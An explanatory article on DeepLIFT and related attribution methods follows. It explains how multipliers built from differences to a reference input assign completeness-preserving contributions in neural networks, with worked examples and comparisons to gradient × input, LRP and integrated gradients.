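# Attribution by multipliers: how backpropagated differences from a reference assign contributions in neural networks

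## What a contribution score measures and why the gradient can miss it

Multiplier-based attribution explains one output of a neural network by comparing two runs, one on the input of interest and one on a second input, called the reference. It divides the difference between the two outputs among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the letters of a DNA sequence. Each part receives a signed number, its contribution, and the contributions add up to the whole difference, a property called completeness. A group at Stanford University introduced the approach in 2016 and 2017 under the name DeepLIFT. It takes little more computation than an ordinary derivative. The derivative, which many people use instead, measures something else and can be zero for a feature that plainly mattered.

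### Units, layers and backpropagation

A neural network consists of many small units in layers. A typical unit takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up together with a constant, the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation:

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Training sets the weights and biases. Attribution happens afterwards and leaves them alone.

A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so most units then pass $z$ through a nonlinear function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs $\max(0, z)$, which is $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It is steep near $z = 0$ and nearly flat when $z$ is far from 0.

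The derivative of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes by a tiny amount. If $x$ feeds $h$ and $h$ feeds $y$, the chain rule multiplies the two rates, $dy/dx = dy/dh \cdot dh/dx$. If $x$ reaches $y$ by several routes, the derivative is the sum of the products along each route. Backpropagation applies this rule backwards from the output, computing the derivative for each unit once and reusing it for the layer below, so one backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every input. Training uses the same procedure to find how an error depends on the weights, but attribution holds the weights fixed and treats the inputs as the variables. The resulting list of derivatives, one per input, is the gradient.

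### Dividing a change and predicting a nudge

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, posed the attribution problem for image classifiers: write the prediction $f(x)$ as a sum of terms, one per pixel, with positive terms for evidence that an object is present and negative terms for evidence against it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made the comparison explicit. When people blame a cause, they argued, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened in its absence, and the reference input stands in for that absence. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, give the target that most of them share. With $x'$ for the reference and $\phi_i$ for the contribution of input $i$,

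$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how the output would change if an input changed slightly from its current value. Sensitivity differs from contribution even in its units. If a network predicts rainfall in millimetres from temperature in degrees, the sensitivity is in millimetres per degree and the contribution is in millimetres.

The gradient and the contribution score can rank the same features in opposite order. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison of attribution methods for geoscience, uses the function $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ at the point $(0, 0)$, where the value is $0 + 1 = 1$. The derivative is 1 with respect to $X_1$ and 0 with respect to $X_2$, so the output is sensitive only to $X_1$. Yet the whole value of 1 comes from the cosine term, and so from $X_2$. This attribution depends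 on a reference that the example leaves unstated. If the reference is $(0, \pi/2)$, where the function is 0, $X_2$ contributes the full change of 1, but if the reference is $(0, 0)$ itself, there is no change to divide between the features.

Bach and colleagues had already objected to using sensitivities as explanations, arguing that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its derivative there. For example, the slope is zero at both a hilltop and a valley floor, although their heights differ. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that sensitivity scores decompose the squared size of the gradient, which measures local variation, rather than the function's value. The gradient is still useful for finding which pixel to adjust to shift a prediction, but the same map is misleading when a report presents it as the list of pixels that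 produced the prediction.

### Gradient × input

The cheapest repair is to multiply each derivative by the value of its input:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input at least gives a score in the units of the output. For a linear model, this product is the coefficient times the feature value, which practitioners already inspect. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), the preprint that introduced DeepLIFT, described the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The product therefore uses an input of all zeros as its reference, even if the user did not choose one.

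That hidden choice of reference affects the scores. In the geoscience comparison, the researchers trained a network on synthetic images in which the pixels of square and circular frames had the value 1 and all others 0. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate, so every prediction stayed the same. The gradient map barely changed, but gradient × input changed drastically. The bodies of the frames now had the value 0 and so received a score of 0, although the task depends only on the frames. The product still describes a comparison with a reference, but that reference is now an image made entirely of frame pixels, which nobody would choose deliberately.

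If zero is a poor reference point, it is easy to choose another and multiply the derivative by the input's difference from it. This does not fix the next two failures, because they come from the derivative itself.

### Saturation: a zero score for inputs that mattered

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrated the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs and one ReLU:

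$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$$

With both inputs at 0, the pre-activation is 1, the ReLU outputs 1 and $y = 0$. With both inputs at 1, the pre-activation is $-1$, the ReLU outputs 0 and $y = 1$. Only the two inputs can have caused this rise in the output from 0 to 1.

At $(1, 1)$, the derivative of $y$ with respect to the ReLU's output is $-1$, but the derivative of the ReLU is 0 because its pre-activation is $-1$. The chain rule multiplies the two, so both inputs get a gradient of zero. Gradient × input is therefore zero for both inputs too, and accounts for none of the rise of 1 in $y$.

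Erasing inputs one at a time does no better. Setting $i_1$ to 0 while leaving $i_2$ at 1 brings the pre-activation to 0, but the ReLU still outputs 0 and $y$ is still 1. By symmetry, the same is true of erasing only $i_2$. Either input alone is enough to keep $y$ at 1, so erasing them in succession produces the entire drop at the second step, whichever input is erased second. Erasure is also slow because each test needs its own forward pass, and the number of passes grows quickly when testing combinations of inputs to detect this redundancy.

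The gradient can miss an effect even without redundant inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues used the one-input version, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, although erasing the input would change the output from 1 to 0.

Smooth units have a milder form of the same problem. At a pre-activation of 10, the sigmoid outputs about 0.99995 and its derivative is about 0.000045, so a backward pass shrinks every score that passes through that unit by a factor of more than 20,000. Shrikumar and colleagues were particularly concerned about recurrent networks, which process sequences and use sigmoids as gates, because a gate that is firmly open or shut may be decisive for the output and still have almost no gradient. *Null importance* (2026) reports measurements of this effect. Saliency maps (images of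 the gradient, pixel by pixel) and gradient × input were both close to zero for samples that the model had classified correctly, which are the predictions one would most often want to explain.

### Thresholds: a large score for a small effect

The gradient can also overstate a contribution. A single ReLU with a bias of $-10$ outputs $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$, which is 0.1 when $x = 10.1$. The derivative there is 1, so gradient × input assigns $x$ a contribution of 10.1, about a hundred times the output. Assigning the bias a contribution of $-10$ would make the contributions sum to the output, but the bias is a constant of the network and does not change between the reference and the input.

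The score is also unstable. At $x = 9.9$ the unit is off and the score is 0. Increasing $x$ by 0.2 raises the score to 10.1 but raises the output by only 0.1. Two nearly identical inputs can therefore get very different explanations because they lie on opposite sides of the bend.

The 2017 DeepLIFT paper has evidence on both sides of whether these failures matter in trained networks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used attribution scores to pick pixels whose erasure should turn one digit into another. Gradient × input did about as well as integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from the reference to the input and so avoids both failures. They inferred that saturation and thresholding are uncommon on that data. The inference is indirect and rests on one small network, but it is a reason not to assume that the gradient always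 fails.

The results were different on simulated DNA, where the network had to detect motifs, short letter patterns to which particular proteins bind. A good score should rise steadily with the strength of the match. Gradient × input, computed in this test with differences from a background reference, jumped abruptly once a match passed a certain strength and hardly distinguished between stronger matches. Some weak matches scored far too high. A threshold would produce this pattern, because a unit that detects a motif is off until the match is good enough, and its derivative jumps to full size when it switches on.

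### Tangent slope and chord slope

The graph of a ReLU's output against its pre-activation is flat at zero for negative pre-activations and rises with slope 1 for positive ones. The reference input and the actual input each give the unit a pre-activation, which determines a point on this graph.

The tangent slope is the ordinary derivative at one point, in these examples the second dot. It is 0 anywhere on the flat part and 1 anywhere on the climb. The chord slope belongs to the straight line through both dots. With $z^0$ for the reference pre-activation and $z$ for the actual one, it is

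$$\frac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{z - z^0}$$

Four cases cover most of what can happen at a ReLU:

| Pre-activation, reference → actual | Output, reference → actual | Tangent slope | Chord slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → −1 (the saturation example) | 1 → 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −10 → 0.1 (the threshold example, from $x = 0$) | 0 → 0.1 | 1 | about 0.0099 |
| 2 → 5 | 2 → 5 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 → −2 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying a chord slope by the change in pre-activation gives the exact change in output, whatever the graph does between the two dots, because the denominator cancels. In the threshold example, the change in pre-activation is 10.1, and $10.1 \times 0.0099$ is 0.1, the true output. The tangent slope has this property only if the graph is straight between the dots, as in the third row. In the first row, the unit has crossed the bend onto the flat part, where the derivative doesn't reflect the slope before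 the bend. For the sigmoid at a pre-activation of 10, with a reference of 0, the chord slope is about 0.05, roughly a thousand times the tangent slope.

The gradient misses contributions here mainly because of biases. In a ReLU network without biases, an all-zero reference puts every unit's pre-activation at 0, where the ReLU bends. The chord from that point then has the same slope as the tangent on either side of the bend, so gradient × input adds up exactly to the output. (Sarpong and Commey state that it does so only for linear functions, which is slightly too strict.) Trained networks usually have biases, and both examples above depend on theirs.

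The last row of the table shows that the chord slope can also be zero where the gradient is zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a paper on explaining language models, works through the unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $(0, 0)$, where the pre-activation is $-2$ and the gradient is zero, although larger inputs would switch the unit on. If the unit is also off at the reference, the chord slope is zero too, which seems right because the unit's output is the same at both points. With a reference of $(2, 2)$, where the unit outputs 2, the chord slope would be 0.5. The chord slope therefore depends on the choice of reference as well as on the input.

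### From relevance propagation to DeepLIFT

Saliency maps, which Simonyan and colleagues proposed for image networks in 2013, used the plain gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) came out in July 2015 as an alternative meant to explain the prediction itself. Bach and colleagues start with the output value as the "relevance" of the output unit and pass it backwards. Their basic rule divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their shares of its weighted sum. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues showed that this conservation requirement does not determine a unique answer by giving a rule that satisfies it but assigns every input the same sign as the prediction, so no feature could count as evidence against the prediction.

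In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues applied LRP's basic rule to two successive layers and found that the activation between them cancels, leaving the same product of weights that the chain rule gives. For networks of ReLUs and other piecewise-linear units, with the bias included in each weighted sum, LRP therefore reduces to gradient × input and has the same saturation and threshold failures. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed recording a reference activation for every unit and sending multipliers, built from differences between actual and reference activations, back through the network in place of derivatives.

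The full DeepLIFT paper followed in 2017 and added a way to treat positive and negative influences on a unit separately. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients the same year. They agreed that the gradient can miss a contribution where the function is flat, and described DeepLIFT and LRP as methods that avoid the flat regions by replacing the gradient with a "discrete" one, taken over a large step. They objected that these methods work unit by unit, so two networks that compute the same function with different internal structure can receive different scores.

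## Computing contributions with multipliers and one backward pass

DeepLIFT takes little computation because it works unit by unit, the feature that Sundararajan and colleagues objected to. The calculation for each unit uses only that unit's own values from the two runs, and one formula combines these local results across the whole network. It has the same form as the chain rule, but with slopes over finite steps in place of derivatives.

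### Differences, contributions and multipliers

A reference input fixes a reference value for every unit, because anyone can run the network on that input and record what each unit outputs. A unit's difference from reference is its value on the actual input minus the recorded value:

$$\Delta x = x - x^0$$

Let $t$ be the target, the unit whose change needs explaining, and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be units that feed into it. DeepLIFT assigns each of them a contribution $C(x_i \to t)$ so that completeness holds:

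$$\sum_i C(x_i \to t) = \Delta t$$

The $x_i$ can be the network's inputs or the units of any layer between the inputs and $t$. Shrikumar and colleagues require only that the $x_i$ be necessary and sufficient to compute $t$. One whole layer usually meets this condition, but two successive layers together do not, because every change in the lower layer would count again in the upper one.

The multiplier is the contribution per unit of difference:

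$$m(x \to t) = \frac{C(x \to t)}{\Delta x}$$

The multiplier $m$ is analogous to the partial derivative $\partial t/\partial x$ and has the same units, but it describes a finite change. The contribution of $x$ is $m \cdot \Delta x$, so an input with the same value in the actual and reference runs always contributes zero.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) treats these contributions as terms in a simple model of the network, where each input is either on, at its actual value, or off, at its reference value. The model predicts the reference output plus the contributions of all inputs that are on. This prediction is exact when every input is off, and completeness makes it exact when every input is on, but it may not be exact when only some are on.

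### The chain rule for multipliers

Suppose inputs $x_i$ feed units $y_j$, which in turn feed a target $z$, and that the multipliers across each of the two steps are known. DeepLIFT defines the multiplier across both steps as

$$m(x_i \to z) = \sum_j m(x_i \to y_j)\, m(y_j \to z)$$

The proof that this preserves completeness takes four lines. It assumes completeness within each step, which means that $\sum_i m(x_i \to y_j)\,\Delta x_i = \Delta y_j$ for every $j$, and $\sum_j m(y_j \to z)\,\Delta y_j = \Delta z$. Adding up the contributions of all the inputs to $z$ then gives:

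$$\sum_i m(x_i \to z)\,\Delta x_i = \sum_i \sum_j m(x_i \to y_j)\, m(y_j \to z)\,\Delta x_i$$

$$= \sum_j m(y_j \to z) \sum_i m(x_i \to y_j)\,\Delta x_i$$

$$= \sum_j m(y_j \to z)\,\Delta y_j$$

$$= \Delta z$$

The first line inserts the definition. The second swaps the order of two finite sums and takes $m(y_j \to z)$ outside the inner one. The third uses completeness from the inputs to each $y_j$, and the fourth uses completeness from the $y_j$ to $z$. The multipliers across the two steps are therefore complete, and treating those two steps as one extends the argument to any number of layers.

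In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues derived the same formula from a principle of inheritance. If $x$ accounts for some fraction of the change in $y$, it inherits that fraction of $y$'s contribution to the target. Summing over all the units that $x$ feeds and dividing by $\Delta x$ gives the chain rule.

The proof assumes only that the local multipliers are complete, so it also holds for an unreasonable local rule whose contributions sum to the output's difference from its reference value. A correct total is therefore good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but it gives almost no support for how the total is divided among the inputs.

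Sundararajan and colleagues state that the chain rule does not hold for discrete gradients in general. This is true of networks whose units have several inputs. A finite change in such a network can be divided in more than one way, and the chain rule's division depends on which intermediate units the network happens to contain. But the inequality they give as support is for a single chain of functions, where the rule does hold, because the change in the middle function appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator and cancels.

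### The linear rule

Writing out a unit's pre-activation for both runs and subtracting gives

$$\Delta z = \Big(b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big) - \Big(b + \sum_i w_i x_i^0\Big) = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i$$

The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels. Each input's contribution is $w_i\,\Delta x_i$, so its multiplier is the weight $w_i$. Convolutional layers follow the same rule because each unit also takes a weighted sum, over a small patch of the layer below.

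Completeness alone allows other multipliers. If $z = x_1 + x_2$ and the inputs change by 2 and 1, multipliers of 1.5 and 0 also produce the right total of 3. The weights are the better choice because changing $x_i$ by $\Delta x_i$ changes a weighted sum by $w_i\,\Delta x_i$, whatever the other inputs do. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025), which applies DeepLIFT to neural network decoders, calls the linear rule exact for a linear network.

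Biases receive no contribution under this rule, but they still affect the scores. A bias shifts a unit's pre-activation in both runs, which changes the part of the nonlinear function that lies between the two values.

### The Rescale rule

A ReLU, sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent (tanh) takes a single input, its pre-activation $z$, and outputs $h = f(z)$. With only one input to receive the change, completeness leaves no freedom. The contribution of $z$ must be the whole of $\Delta h$, and the multiplier is the chord slope:

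$$m(z \to h) = \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta z}$$

(DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, makes room for a choice by splitting $\Delta z$ into a positive and a negative part.)

When $\Delta z$ is close to zero, the formula divides one tiny number by another, and rounding errors can dominate the result. Shrikumar and colleagues use the derivative there instead, because the chord slope approaches it as $\Delta z$ approaches zero. Any error this adds to the total is small, because the multiplier is multiplied by a tiny $\Delta z$.

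The derivative is also needed when $\Delta z$ is exactly zero. Suppose $z = x_1 + x_2$, and $x_1$ rises by 1 while $x_2$ falls by 1. The pre-activation is unchanged, so the unit as a whole contributes nothing. With the derivative as the multiplier, the two inputs contribute $f'(z)$ and $-f'(z)$ to the unit's output. A multiplier of zero would also satisfy completeness, but it would give both inputs a score of zero even though they had opposite effects.

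This case also shows why DeepLIFT passes multipliers backwards instead of contributions. Dividing the unit's contribution among its inputs directly would give $x_1$ the fraction $\Delta x_1/\Delta z = 1/0$ of a contribution of 0, which is undefined. The 2016 preprint avoids such divisions by passing multipliers backwards and multiplying by each input's difference at the end.

### The procedure

The whole calculation for one input and one target takes seven steps:

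1. Choose a reference input and a target $t$.
2. Run the network on the reference and store every pre-activation and every output.
3. Run the network on the actual input and store the same values.
4. Subtract the stored values to get $\Delta$ for every unit.
5. Set the multiplier of the target to 1 and those of all other units in its layer to 0.
6. Go backwards one layer at a time. To pass a nonlinear unit, multiply the multiplier of its output by $\Delta h/\Delta z$, or by the derivative if $\Delta z$ is nearly zero. To pass a weighted sum, multiply by the connecting weight, and add up the results for each lower unit over everything it feeds.
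7. At the input layer, multiply each multiplier by $\Delta x_i$, and check that the products sum to $\Delta t$.

### A network with two hidden units

The following network is small enough to work by hand:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad z_2 = 1 - x_1$$

$$y = 2\,\text{ReLU}(z_1) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(z_2)$$

The actual input is $(2, 1)$ and the reference is $(0, 0)$. With $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the outputs of the two ReLUs, the forward passes give:

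| Unit | Reference run | Actual run | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $z_1$ | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| $h_1$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $z_2$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $y$ | −3 | 4 | 7 |

The contributions have to account for a rise of 7. The backward pass starts at $y$ with a multiplier of 1. The linear rule gives the ReLU outputs their weights as multipliers:

$$m(h_1 \to y) = 2, \qquad m(h_2 \to y) = -3$$

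The chord slopes are $2/3$ for $h_1$ and $(-1)/(-2) = 1/2$ for $h_2$, and so

$$m(z_1 \to y) = \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 2 = \tfrac{4}{3}, \qquad m(z_2 \to y) = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot (-3) = -\tfrac{3}{2}$$

The input $x_1$ feeds $z_1$ with weight 1 and $z_2$ with weight $-1$, while $x_2$ feeds only $z_1$:

$$m(x_1 \to y) = 1 \cdot \tfrac{4}{3} + (-1) \cdot \left(-\tfrac{3}{2}\right) = \tfrac{17}{6}, \qquad m(x_2 \to y) = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

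Multiplying by the differences 2 and 1 gives the contributions:

$$C(x_1 \to y) = \tfrac{17}{3}, \qquad C(x_2 \to y) = \tfrac{4}{3}, \qquad \tfrac{17}{3} + \tfrac{4}{3} = 7$$

Gradient × input differs only in using the derivatives of the ReLUs at the actual input, which are 1 for $z_1$ and 0 for $z_2$. Both inputs then have a gradient of 2, and their scores are 4 and 2. These sum to 6, which equals neither the rise of 7 nor the output of 4.

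The total is off by only 1, but the errors in the individual contributions are larger. The same backward pass gives the hidden units' contributions, $3 \cdot \frac{4}{3} = 4$ for $z_1$ and $(-2) \cdot (-\frac{3}{2}) = 3$ for $z_2$. With tangent slopes in place of chord slopes, these products would be 6 and 0. The gradient overstates the first unit's contribution because that unit is off for part of the path from the reference to the actual input, which is the threshold problem. It gives the second unit a contribution of zero because that unit is off at the actual input. But in the reference run the second unit subtracted 3 from $y$, so switching it off raised $y$ by 3.

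Each input's contribution can also be split by the path it takes through the network. Of the $17/3$ that $x_1$ contributes, $8/3$ comes through the first ReLU and $3$ through the second. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a paper on explaining image classifiers, uses this property to compute input scores that account only for a few chosen concepts. In the layer just below the output, it sums over only the units for those concepts.

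Switching one input at a time from its reference value to its actual value tests how accurate the additive model is. With only $x_1$ switched, the output rises by 5 to 2, but the additive model predicts a rise of $17/3$. With only $x_2$ switched, the output stays at −3, but the additive model predicts a rise of $4/3$. The discrepancy comes from the first ReLU, whose effect depends on both inputs together. Rescale divides the ReLU's total effect of 4 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 2 to 1, because the inputs moved $z_1$ in that ratio.

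### The cost of a set of scores

By the chain rule, the multiplier from an input to the output is the sum, over every path between them, of the product of the weights and chord slopes along that path. Even a modest network can have a huge number of paths. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 units each. A single pixel has $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$ paths to a given output, and the image's 784 pixels together have about 205 million.

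The backward pass computes the multiplier of each hidden unit once and reuses it for every path from below, however many paths lead from the unit up to the output. It therefore never has to list the 205 million paths. They run over about 664,000 weights, and the pass uses each weight once. The same reuse makes ordinary backpropagation practical, and it works here because the chain rule for multipliers has the same form as the ordinary chain rule.

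For $n$ input features and one target, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Passes through the network |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients with $k$ steps | $k$ forward, $k$ backward |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | $n + 1$ forward |

If many inputs share a reference, the network needs to run a forward pass on that reference only once, and the computation per input falls to that of gradient × input.

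For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, occlusion (erasing features one at a time) needs 10,001 forward passes, and Ancona and colleagues mention a method of this kind that could take hours for a single image. Occlusion also doesn't guarantee completeness. In the worked network, resetting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 7 and resetting $x_2$ lowers it by 2, and the total of 9 does not equal the output's difference from its reference value. However, each occlusion score measures the effect of an actual change to the input, which a backpropagated score does not.

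Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that integrated gradients needed 20 to 300 steps to approximate its integral to within 5%. For a translation system they used 100 to 1,000 steps, because that network was highly nonlinear. Easier networks can need far fewer. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues got comparable results with 5 steps and with 10. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes an R package for attribution that uses 50 by default. Because DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, it reduces computation by a factor of between a handful and several hundred, depending on the network.

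Occlusion can take fewer passes than multipliers when many outputs need explaining. Multipliers require a separate backward pass for each output, while one occlusion pass measures a feature's effect on all of them. For a network with 50 input features and 1,000 classes, a full table of scores takes 51 forward passes by occlusion and 1,000 backward passes by multipliers.

### Rescale as backpropagation with a different slope

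Ancona and colleagues showed that the Rescale procedure is ordinary backpropagation with one substitution. The linear rule uses the weight as the multiplier, and the weight is also the derivative of a weighted sum, so those layers need no change. Only the nonlinear units differ. Replacing each unit's derivative $f'(z)$ by some other function $g(z)$ gives a modified derivative, which is a sum over the paths from $x_i$ to $y$:

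$$\frac{\partial^g y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \Big(\prod w\Big)\Big(\prod g(z)\Big)$$

The products run over the weights and nonlinear units on each path. Three attribution methods then differ only in $g$ and in what multiplies the result at the end:

| Method | $g(z)$ | Final factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $f'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
| ε-LRP | $f(z)/z$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule | $\dfrac{f(z)-f(z^0)}{z-z^0}$ | $x_i - x_i^0$ |

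The substitution is easy to implement because deep-learning frameworks let a programmer override the derivative of an operation and leave the rest of backpropagation alone. Captum, an attribution library for the PyTorch framework, implements the Rescale rule this way. The formulation covers networks whose units add their inputs and apply one-input functions, but units that multiply two signals need separate treatment.

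The entry for ε-LRP is less obvious, since layer-wise relevance propagation never mentions slopes. With $R_i$ for the relevance of a lower unit and $R_j$ for that of an upper one, its proportional rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Here $z_j$ includes the bias, and ε is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero. Suppose that the relevance of each upper unit is its output times some factor, $R_j = f(z_j)\,M_j$. This holds at the target, whose relevance is its own output, with $M = 1$. Inserting it in the rule and neglecting ε gives

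$$R_i = x_i \sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\,M_j$$

The relevance of the lower unit is again its output times a factor, and the new factor is the old one multiplied by the weight and $f(z_j)/z_j$. The same step applies to every layer down to the input, so ε-LRP is backpropagation with $f(z)/z$ in place of the derivative.

Integrated gradients averages the derivative of the whole network along the straight path from the reference to the input, while Rescale averages each unit's derivative separately and multiplies the averages. The two methods can differ in deeper networks, but they agree when there is a single hidden layer, because every pre-activation moves at a constant rate along the path and the average of a unit's derivative is therefore its chord slope. Integrated gradients also assigns $17/3$ and $4/3$ in the worked network.

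Rescale and integrated gradients give different contributions once we add another layer. Let the output $y$ pass through one more ReLU, so that the final value rises from 0 to 4. The chord slope of the new unit is $4/7$, and Rescale multiplies both contributions by it, giving about 3.24 for $x_1$ and 0.76 for $x_2$. Integrated gradients gives 2.83 and 1.17. The new ReLU is off for the first $5/12$ of the path, so integrated gradients assigns nothing for changes in $y$ during that stretch. That is when $x_1$, which alone switches off $h_2$, does most of the switching. Rescale applies the same factor of $4/7$ to early and late changes. *OPTIMUS-Prime* describes DeepLIFT as a single-point estimate that replaces the repeated gradients of integrated gradients, and this shortcut causes differences of this size. Ancona and colleagues nevertheless found the two methods highly correlated on most of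 the networks they tested.

### When the methods give the same scores

Two methods in the table of slopes are equivalent if their slopes agree at every unit. The slope for ε-LRP is $f(z)/z$, which is $z/z = 1$ for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off. These are also the ReLU's derivatives, so ε-LRP reduces to gradient × input in ReLU networks, with or without biases. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) proved this by induction over the layers in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. They treated each bias as an extra input with the constant value 1, which also lets the scores add up to the output. In the worked network, ε-LRP assigns 4 to $x_1$, 2 to $x_2$ and −2 to the bias of $z_1$, which sum to the output of 4.

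Kindermans and colleagues also found that this LRP rule produced very crisp score maps for handwritten digits, partly because the background pixels were zero and so had to score zero. When the researchers added random noise to the digit images, the maps got worse as the noise grew, while the plain gradient stayed fairly stable. Rescale also forces a zero score wherever the input equals the reference, because it multiplies by the difference from reference at the end.

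The equivalence with gradient × input holds only when ε is negligible. With a larger ε, an active ReLU passes down the fraction $z/(z+\varepsilon)$ of its relevance. At innsight's default of 0.01, a unit with a pre-activation of 2 passes on 99.5% and a unit with a pre-activation of 0.01 passes on half, so ε suppresses weakly active units. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024), which trains image classifiers using their attribution maps, uses a nonzero ε, partly because an earlier technique for suppressing relevance on the image background converged better with a nonzero ε than with gradient × input.

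Rescale agrees with ε-LRP when its chord slope becomes $f(z)/z$, which happens when both $z^0$ and $f(z^0)$ are zero. An all-zero reference meets this condition at every unit if the network has no biases and all its nonlinear functions satisfy $f(0) = 0$, as ReLU and tanh do, because every layer then outputs zeros for the reference.

Gradient × input, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule assign the same contributions in a ReLU network with no biases and an all-zero reference. If the activation is tanh instead, only Rescale and ε-LRP agree. At $z = 2$, both use a slope of $0.964/2 = 0.482$, while gradient × input uses the derivative, which is 0.071.

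Koenen and Wright cite Ancona and colleagues for the claim that Rescale with a zero reference coincides with both gradient × input and LRP whenever the activation functions pass through the origin, but they omit the condition on biases. The worked network is a counterexample to the claim as they state it. Its ReLUs pass through the origin and its reference is zero, but its biases are −1 and 1, and Rescale gives $17/3$ and $4/3$ where the other two methods give 4 and 2. The tanh example shows that Rescale can differ from gradient × input even without biases.

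Even with biases or a nonzero reference, a ReLU's chord slope equals its derivative whenever the unit is on in both runs or off in both. Rescale can therefore differ from the gradient times the input's difference from reference only through units that switch on or off between the two runs. If few units switch, the gradient method gives nearly the same answer and takes less computation. In the worked network, both units switch.

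### Why f(z)/z breaks down for the sigmoid and softplus

The ratio $f(z)/z$ is a chord slope only if the function passes through the origin. The sigmoid outputs 0.5 at $z = 0$. Softplus, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, is a smooth relative of the ReLU and outputs about 0.69 there. For either function, the numerator stays well above zero as the denominator shrinks, and the ratio grows without limit. The following values are for the sigmoid:

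| $z$ | $\sigma(z)/z$ (ε-LRP) | Chord slope from $z^0 = 0$ | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 50.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −0.01 | −49.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so no chord between two points on the curve can be steeper than that. The ratio in ε-LRP is about two hundred times that bound at $z = 0.01$, and only ε limits it. The ratio is also negative for every negative $z$, although the sigmoid always rises with its pre-activation. At $z = -2$, for example, an input that pushed the pre-activation up receives a negative share even though it raised the output. For tanh, in contrast, $f(z)/z$ approaches 1 as $z$ approaches 0, which matches the derivative there.

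Ancona and colleagues found this failure in practice. They trained four convolutional networks, identical except for the nonlinear function, on handwritten digits. ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful scores on the sigmoid and softplus networks, where its values were concentrated on a few pixels. They suggested that the very large ratios near $z = 0$ were the cause, but did not test this separately. These two networks classified 98.6% and 98.8% of the test digits correctly, against 99.1% for the ReLU network and 98.8% for the tanh network, so poor training is an unlikely explanation.

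## Choosing the reference input and the output to explain

The user first has to choose a reference to compare the input with and a value in the network to explain. The rest is arithmetic, so a poor choice of either gives misleading scores even if every later step is correct.

### The reference determines the question

Changing the reference changes what the attribution explains. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) demonstrated this with a network that predicts whether a person will die within fifteen years. They explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man twice, once against people from the whole survey and once against older men only. Against the whole survey, his age and sex had large scores, because that group includes many women and younger people. Against older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his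 physical activity mattered much more, since older people are less active on average. Both explanations are correct, but an epidemiologist would rarely compare a 74-year-old man with the general population.

His sex scored zero in the second comparison because a feature that equals its reference value always does, even if the network depends heavily on it. This can be useful when part of an input carries no information. In *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences*, some inputs contain masked stretches of this kind. The researchers copied those stretches unchanged into every reference, so they always scored zero.

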